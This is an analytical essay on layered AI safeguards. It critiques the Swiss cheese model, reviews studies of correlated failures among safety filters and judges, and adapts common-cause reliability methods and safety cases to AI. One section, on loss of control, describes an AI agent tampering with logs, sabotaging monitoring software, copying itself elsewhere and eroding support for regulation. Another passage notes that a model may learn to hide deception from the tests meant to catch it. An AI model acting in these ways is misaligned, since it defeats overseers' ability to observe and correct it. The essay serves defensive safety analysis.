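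Luck partly determines which alerts get past both teams, but the main danger is the launch schedule, which any manager could have looked up. Hopkins similarly argues that major accidents usually happen because barriers that were supposed to be in place were not, and he thinks the organization is the underlying cause. He concedes that barriers are often not fully independent but says that this "is not the fault of the model".

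That is fair to Reason, but it doesn't excuse people who use his model to multiply miss rates. Course notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare trace the assumption of randomness to models that explain accidents by component failure, because engineers need it to calculate the probability of a loss. The criticism about randomness is therefore fair to make of a design like CivicShield, which cites Reason and multiplies its layers' failure rates, but not of Winfield and colleagues, who used the model to trace a robot's four failed ways of detecting a fall to one unreliable hub.

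### One researcher, both views

Dan Hendrycks has done more than most AI researchers to spread the Swiss cheese metaphor, as lead author of the 2021 and 2023 papers that use it. Between those papers, he co-wrote one of the clearest statements of the opposing view, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). It was meant to give researchers better ways of thinking about existential risks, those that could permanently limit humanity's potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that older methods look for a "root cause" that sets off a sequence of events, and miss feedback, multiple causes and unexpected interactions. They called safety an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and can't be found in any one part. Their diagram of the people and organizations that control an AI system comes from Leveson's work.

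They used this criticism to defend a wide range of research, not to question layered protection. They worried that reviewers might expect every safety paper to fix a particular failure. If accidents have many indirect causes, a researcher can also help by making a safety feature cheaper, improving an organization's safety culture or reducing the false alarms operators have to deal with.

The same section of the paper recommends defense in depth, and a later section says that research on the four problems of the 2021 agenda can provide it. An engineer can consistently build several layers and believe that accidents have tangled causes. But the paper didn't discuss how emergence affects the layers. If safety belongs to the whole system, four good layers don't guarantee a safe system, and a new layer can make the others worse. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that better detectors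 of unusual behavior could reduce alarm fatigue, but a poor detector would increase it, and tired operators might then ignore a good detector's warning.

Their way of counting reliability, in "nines", raises a similar problem. A system that works with probability *p* has

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

nines, so 90 percent reliability is one nine and 99.99 percent is four. The formula is correct for a whole system, but adding up the nines of the layers, like multiplying their miss rates, gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently. Hendrycks and Mazeika did write that hazards "are neither isolated nor independent", though they were explaining why indirect causes matter.

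The 2023 overview used the Swiss cheese metaphor again a year later, and the passage around the figure did not discuss the metaphor's limits as a model of accidents. Hendrycks may have thought a simple picture suited a general audience, as Reason had when he wrote for doctors. The overview did recommend loose coupling, which addresses one kind of harmful interaction, the spread of a fault from one part to the rest. That advice draws heavily on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another.

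Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) has a chapter on safety engineering that covers principles of safe design, lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and rare events with very large consequences. The chapter's recommended reading includes Perrow's *Normal Accidents* and Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. According to Hopkins, Leveson writes in that book that Reason "reinvented the domino model". Students who follow the reading list will therefore encounter a harsh version of the criticism, and could usefully read Hopkins next.

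### From components to systems

Kroll and colleagues carried over more of the criticism than the other writers in this group. Their title refers to Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at any Speed*, a 1965 book that challenged the car industry's habit of blaming crashes on reckless drivers. It also refers to AUC, the area under a curve, a common score for how well a model tells two kinds of case apart. Kroll and colleagues argue that a model can score well on such measures and still be part of a dangerous system.

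They regard most work on AI safety as an attempt to improve components. Alignment training and benchmarks concern the model, and filters and guardrails are new components around it. They cite two of Bengio's 2025 reports as sources for this list, so their criticism applies to some of the safeguards shown as slices in the reports' diagram. They also take up an argument from Roel Dobbe, who has written on system safety and AI, that companies pass responsibility for safety down to front-line developers and users by treating better performance as safety.

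Kroll and colleagues propose mostly organizational remedies. A company should have safety staff in senior positions, reward people who habitually look for problems, examine its near misses, and keep records that trace each requirement to someone responsible for it. Reason would probably have agreed with these, since they are ways of finding latent conditions. Kroll and colleagues also say that in many famous disasters people knew about the danger beforehand but didn't act on it, for social and economic reasons. Reason argued much the same about the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Kroll and colleagues dismissed his model in a parenthesis, though it shares a good deal with their own view.

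The claim about known dangers also needs some caution, because after an explosion an investigator can pick out the memo that predicted it from among hundreds that predicted things that never happened. Kroll and colleagues say we should normally assume people made the best judgments they could with the information they had. Dekker would agree, but this assumption fits awkwardly with the idea that the danger was well known.

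They also criticize the AI researchers too harshly. They say that people worried about AI often assume it is so new that traditional ideas about safety won't work, citing a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues as an example. That paper is probably *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which used Reason's Swiss cheese metaphor and discussed Boeing's 737 MAX. Hendrycks also drew on Leveson's work a year later. A filter that stops someone from getting a recipe for a nerve agent is a control in Leveson's terms, not just an improvement in performance, though a company still has to ask who checks that it works.

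### Applying Leveson to loss of control

Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* uses systems theory to explain accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of events. Each part of a system, from an engineer to a regulator, has to keep the parts below it within safe limits, and an analyst looks for places where this control is missing or too weak.

People who discuss AI safety online have applied this approach to the risk of humans losing control of AI. Someone who modeled this risk at the UK AI Security Institute in 2024 started from one of Leveson's diagrams. From bottom to top, a simple version has an AI agent, the teams that train it and monitor its use, the company's leaders, and then society, including courts, insurers and regulators.

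At each level, the analyst asks whether the people in charge can observe what is happening, understand it, decide well and act in time. Tampered logs would keep a company from observing what its model does. A regulator may receive accurate reports but have too few experts to understand them, or it may understand them but give in to lobbying. If an AI agent has copied itself to computers elsewhere, the company may know what is wrong but be unable to act.

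In Reason's figure, the hazard passes through holes that are already there, but an AI system might make new ones. It could sabotage the software that monitors it, or supply propaganda that weakens public support for regulation. It could also weaken oversight without any hostile purpose. If AI takes over most of a company's research, fewer employees will be able to notice a problem and report it. People might then lose control through a series of setbacks, each making the next more likely, rather than at a single moment when all the holes line up.

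OpenAI's concern about models that plant flaws in the code of safeguards shows that a developer can recognize part of this danger without using Leveson's method. The method is useful because it makes people ask about the company's leaders and regulators as well as its software. However, an analyst can keep enlarging the diagram, and a missing control, like a hole in Reason's model, is often easier to see after an accident. Nobody in these discussions has compared Leveson's method with a careful use of Reason's model on the same AI system, so it is unclear how many more weaknesses analysts would find with Leveson's.

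### What reached which text

The table shows how seven texts on AI treat six criticisms. "Taken up" means the text develops the criticism, "mentioned" means it makes the criticism briefly or makes a closely related one, and "absent" means the criticism doesn't appear where the text discusses layers or the causes of accidents.

| Text | Linear | Static | Vague | Hindsight | Harm without a failed part | Layers may fail together |
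|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 | Taken up | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Taken up | Mentioned |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Shamsujjoha and colleagues, 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
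| Dung and Mai, 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Taken up |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Kroll and colleagues, 2026 | Taken up | Taken up | Absent | Mentioned | Taken up | Mentioned |

Some of these marks are debatable. Bengio and colleagues get a "mentioned" for harm without a failed part because they warn that layers may matter less for systemic risks. Mass unemployment, for instance, could result from AI that does what its makers promised. Hendrycks and Mazeika get a "mentioned" for hindsight because they object to working backward from a failure to a root cause, although their main complaint is that this leaves out other causes.

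The seven texts are too few to represent AI safety research as a whole, and they weren't chosen at random. Five of them use the Swiss cheese picture or recommend defense in depth, while Kroll and colleagues set out to apply safety science to AI. A text may also raise an objection in a passage about something else. The table is therefore better evidence that a criticism has reached AI than that it hasn't.

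The criticism that layers may fail together appears in six of the seven texts, more than any other. It may not have come from critics of the Swiss cheese model, since nuclear engineers and software researchers had long worried about the same problem. It is also the easiest objection to accept, because researchers can test how often layers fail together and can keep the metaphor as long as the layers are different enough.

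Harm without a failed part is much harder for the Swiss cheese model to accommodate, because there may be no hole to draw. The idea appears in four texts, but only Hendrycks and Mazeika, and Kroll and colleagues, develop it, and neither work compares layered protection with emergent safety in detail. Shamsujjoha and colleagues, whose only source for the Swiss cheese model is a general review, would have had good reason to consider such harm. Their agent has guardrails at many points, and one guardrail can easily change the information that the next one receives, as in the case of the child's medicine.

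AI writers have rarely repeated the criticism that the metaphor is vague, although their own use of it provides plenty of evidence. They have used the slices to represent research areas, company practices and pieces of software, usually without noting that others use them differently. They have little reason to object, because the vagueness that frustrated accident investigators is what allowed them to borrow the metaphor.

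## How can a claim of layered safety be checked?

A company that says its chatbot has several layers of protection can't be wrong as long as the layers exist. To show that they make the chatbot safe, it has to make statements that evidence could contradict. If the danger is someone asking about nerve agents, the statements might be:

- The input filter, refusal training and output filter all act on this kind of request.
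- The filters share a base model with the chatbot, but no training examples.
- The output filter misses at most 5 percent of the harmful answers that reach it after the other two layers have failed.
- With any one layer switched off, at most 1 request in 1,000 gets a harmful answer.

An auditor can learn from the company's records which layers act on a request, what those layers share, and where to look for common causes of failure. Measuring miss rates requires tests, and it takes a large number of them to show that a miss rate is very low.

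### Why it is tempting to assume independence

If a filter misses 1 harmful request in 100, the chance that it stops 300 in a row is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. A tester who sees a filter stop 300 in a row can say with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. More generally, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate, with the same confidence, at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, because a run of operations without a complication doesn't prove that a technique is safe.

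By the same rule, showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests get past two layers takes about 30,000 trials without a joint failure. Dung and Mai imagined ten techniques that would all fail together one time in ten billion if they were independent. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 30 billion such trials.

If the company instead tests the two layers separately, running 300 trials on each and seeing no failures, it can multiply 1 in 100 by 1 in 100 to get 1 in 10,000. This takes 600 trials instead of 30,000, but the multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, and the 600 trials provide no evidence for that.

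Suppose 1 harmful request in 200 is in a language that neither filter understands, and both filters miss all of these and nothing else. Each filter then misses fewer than 1 in 100, as the company claims. But together they miss 1 in 200, fifty times the limit the company calculated. If the company tests both filters on the same 300 harmful requests, there is a 22 percent chance that none is in that language and both filters get a perfect score.

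The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what the system will face in use. A test with 30,000 rewordings of 50 requests gives much weaker evidence than a test with 30,000 different requests.

### Testing a layer on what the others missed

Testers can avoid assuming that layers fail independently by giving a later layer only the cases that the earlier one missed. If an input filter misses 1 percent of 30,000 harmful requests, about 300 get past it. If the next layer stops all 300, its conditional miss rate is below 1 in 100, and the joint miss rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Testers still need 30,000 harmful requests, but the second layer handles only 300. This saves a lot of work if the second layer is a team of human reviewers, but very little if most of the work is writing the requests.

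It takes far fewer cases to show that two layers are not independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and the others were four language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that a safeguard should block.

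Two of the judges each missed 59 of these actions, or 10.5 percent. If their failures had been independent, about 1.1 percent of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2 percent did. The second judge therefore missed about half of the actions that the first missed. The fixed rules missed 13.4 percent of all the actions and about 12 percent of those that one of these judges had missed, so they did roughly as well on that judge's misses as on the full set.

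Yang turned such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For the two judges, the formula gives about 1.3, so running both provides the protection of about 1.3 layers. Under a stricter definition of a miss, the four judges together were equivalent to 1.65 layers, while the fixed rules combined with a single judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies helped little.

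Even so, 560 cases were too few to establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. Yang had set in advance how weak the connection between two layers must be to count as independence, and no pair passed the main test. A looser test counted two judges as independent even though they clearly failed together, so Yang rejected it and reported only finding no connection between rules and judges. A company that finds no correlation between its filters may also have tested too few cases to detect one.

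These results hold only for the kinds of action in the test. The rules missed about 6 percent of the actions in two collections that the developers had used to tune or repair the rules. In a third collection, mainly about cloud services and software infrastructure, they missed 52.9 percent. The experiment also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and Yang warned companies facing such an attacker not to rely on the figures.

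The miss rate also depends on how a miss is defined. One judge often referred an action to a person instead of blocking it. It missed 1.4 percent of the actions if referrals count as catches, and 9.8 percent if they don't. Changing the definition reversed five of the study's conclusions. A company that counts referrals as catches should therefore also show that somebody reads them in time.

### Removing or replacing a layer

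The simplest way to measure what a layer contributes is to switch it off in a test and see what else gets through. Yang found that extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. But when the rule set worked alongside any three of the judges, the extra rules caught nothing new, because the judges had already stopped those actions. A company that reported only the rule set's own score would have announced a fifth fewer misses, even though the combined system caught nothing more. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7 percent of the actions on its own, still caught a few that three judges had missed.

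Testers also need to run all the layers together, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that testing safeguards one at a time made the whole system look better than it was.

A layer can also change without the tester noticing. Yang requested one model as a judge but received answers from an older version in 50 of 112 batches. Another judge missed 17 percent of the actions, compared with 6.8 percent for its predecessor, although the instructions had also changed slightly. A miss rate is therefore of little use without the version of every model involved, and the company should treat it as out of date when any of those models changes. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, proposes rechecking the assumptions behind the earlier safeguards after every update.

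### Common causes on oil platforms and in reactors

Engineers in older industries routinely look for common causes of failure and include them in their reliability calculations. Norway's petroleum rules require "sufficient independence" between barriers, which in practice means taking measures to keep them from failing together.

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor that lets it affect several components. For example, sand can wear out two valves at once if they are of the same type and in the same pipe. Engineers can filter out the sand or change what the valves have in common. For two AI filters, the root cause might be a mislabelled training example, and the coupling factor might be that both filters were trained on the same set of examples.

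The beta-factor method puts a number on this. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables its partner. If each of two similar components fails with probability *p* when somebody needs it, then approximately:

chance that both fail = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Suppose two shutdown valves each fail 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If 5 percent of each valve's failures come from a common cause that disables both (a beta of 5 percent), both fail about 6 times in 10,000. With a beta of 12 percent, both fail about 13 times in 10,000. At that beta, a third valve of the same kind would hardly help if the common cause disables all three, because they would still fail together about 12 times in 10,000.

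The figures of 5 and 12 percent are real estimates for such valves. A 2013 industry handbook gave 5 percent, when such values came mostly from expert judgment and the nuclear industry. Hauge and colleagues then reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and suggested 12 percent. Across the seven equipment groups they studied, their values ranged from 11 to 20 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent in the handbook. The maintenance records therefore showed that engineers had underestimated common causes, even after thinking about them for decades. A later edition of the handbook, from the Norwegian research organization SINTEF, has updated the values again.

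Fitting the same formula to the two judges in Yang's experiment gives a beta of about 46 percent. The comparison with valves is loose, and a beta doesn't explain why the judges fail together. Yang estimated how much of their overlap came from some actions being harder to judge, and the answers ranged from 32 to 62 percent depending on the method.

A single percentage can also hide a shared part that engineers already know about. In one of the Norwegian cases, several emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. All of them depended on one hydraulic unit. Technicians had just overhauled that unit and had probably left air in the lines. Hauge and colleagues say the calculation should ideally include such a unit as a separate source of failure. An AI company could do the same with a base model that its chatbot and filters share.

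Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed design for controlling powerful AI systems, applies similar reasoning to AI safeguards. Suppose there is a probability γ of some event that could make every layer fail, and the layers are independent the rest of the time. Then:

joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the layers' miss rates)

This limit never falls below γ, however many layers a company adds. If γ is 1 in 1,000 and the target is 1 in 10,000, improving individual filters isn't enough to show that the company has met the target. The company has to make the common cause rarer, for instance by using different training data.

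Beta and γ are hard to estimate for AI systems. Regulators of American nuclear plants have a database of common-cause failures, and *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the estimates based on it are updated every five years. Such failures fell from about 33 a year around 2000 to about 3 a year between 2017 and 2020. With so few events, the estimates are becoming harder to make. An AI developer that replaces a filter after six months can't build up a record of that kind.

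AI companies could still start counting common cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* collects definitions of the term from several industries. The nuclear industry's definition covers any case in which a shared cause disables two or more components at about the same time, whereas a general standard for safety equipment requires the whole system to fail. The nuclear definition would be more useful for AI, because a harmful answer that two layers missed is a warning even if a third layer stopped it.

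### How far do reliability methods transfer?

In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a former ExxonMobil engineer considers which ideas from industrial risk assessment apply to AI. MIRI is a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligent AI for now, and the engineer agrees.

The distinction between evident and hidden failures transfers well to AI safety. A driver notices a flat tire at once, but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. An output filter is like the spare because its failure can go unnoticed as long as the chatbot refuses harmful requests. Oil companies look for hidden failures by testing their safety equipment regularly, typically once a year for the equipment in the Norwegian study. An AI company could test its filter every night, because it can send a stored set of harmful answers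 directly to the filter without shutting anything down.

Unlike a valve, a model can be trained on the tests used to inspect it. The engineer worries that training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to hide deception better, turning an evident failure into a hidden one. Regular testing is therefore more reliable for a fixed filter than for a model whose training includes the test.

Industrial engineers also report the risk before any safeguards, the safeguards themselves, and the residual risk, which is what remains with the safeguards in place. The difference between the two risks is how much the safeguards reduce the risk. When the essay appeared, the engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk.

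Such estimates usually rest on years or decades of records and a detailed understanding of the equipment, but AI companies have benchmarks instead. The engineer concedes that traditional methods mostly fail for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people. For the risk of human extinction, the essay uses the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5 or 10 percent depending on the wording of the question. It compares this with 3 in 1,000,000, the highest chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept. Compton's colleagues could calculate that risk from known physics, whereas the survey collected opinions. The gap is still large enough to be alarming, but nobody could use the survey figure to decide whether a company needs a fourth filter.

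### What a safety case would add

According to MIRI's engineer, experts in a mature industry who faced a risk this serious would halt work and write safety cases that defend their most important assumptions. For layered safeguards, a safety case would start with a claim about the whole system, such as a limit on how many harmful requests get an answer, and then give the steps that support it. Three steps might look like this:

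| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The output filter stops 95 percent of the harmful answers that reach it | Tests on answers that got past the earlier layers | A new version of the chatbot |
| The two filters share no training examples | Training records from both suppliers | Both suppliers bought the same data |
| Staff close an account within an hour of an alarm | Unannounced drills | Staff shortages during a product launch |

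If the company multiplied its miss rates, the table would have to list independence as a separate step, and a reviewer could ask for evidence of it. The last column also shows when the company must repeat its tests. Eslamimehr's design similarly requires a signed document for each release, with test results, unresolved problems, an expiry date and estimates of how often the layers fail together.

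A safety case can't make up for missing evidence, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to make its argument look stronger than it is. A safety case is most useful when its reviewers are independent of the company and can reject it.

### Keep the picture, amend it or replace it?

Shostack (2026), in *Defenses*, makes a good case for keeping the Swiss cheese picture as a way to prompt ideas. Shostack specializes in threat modeling, which means working out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it. He uses the Swiss cheese model to organize part of the new edition of his book on the subject, with slices for defensive design, defensive coding, security features, products and operations. He thinks people usually discuss defenses too narrowly, and he wants them to consider a broad range before choosing. He also thinks the technically strongest defenses tend to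 be in design and coding. A team about to buy another filter for its chatbot might look at such a picture and consider removing dangerous material from the training data instead.

A team can fill in every slice without learning whether the slices fail together. It is also easy to draw the slices with too few holes. The last slices in Shostack's draft had none, which he noticed while writing about the draft and wants to fix before the book is printed.

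Others keep the Swiss cheese picture but state how the layers depend on one another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems within the law, acknowledges that safeguards may fail together and therefore divides them among different mechanisms, models and organizations. This gives readers a claim they can test along with a picture they already understand. But testing is expensive, and describing how the safeguards differ can't replace it. In Yang's experiment, using a different company's model made little difference, although using a different mechanism made a large one.

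Leveson would replace the Swiss cheese picture with an analysis of control and feedback. The best reason is that harm can occur even when every layer works as specified, as with the child's dose of medicine, and measuring how often layers fail together won't reveal it. An analyst who traced what information each safeguard passes to the next might find that problem before release. However, the analysis takes time and expertise, and it produces a list of missing or weak controls rather than a miss rate, so a company that must show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests succeed would still need to run the tests.

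Shostack's use of the Swiss cheese picture is enough for a planning meeting. A decision to release a dangerous model depends on what gets past all the layers, so a company that uses the picture to justify the release should at least state what the layers have in common and how often they fail together. Leveson's analysis is most worth the extra work when one safeguard changes what another receives, or when the main concern is how the company makes its decisions.
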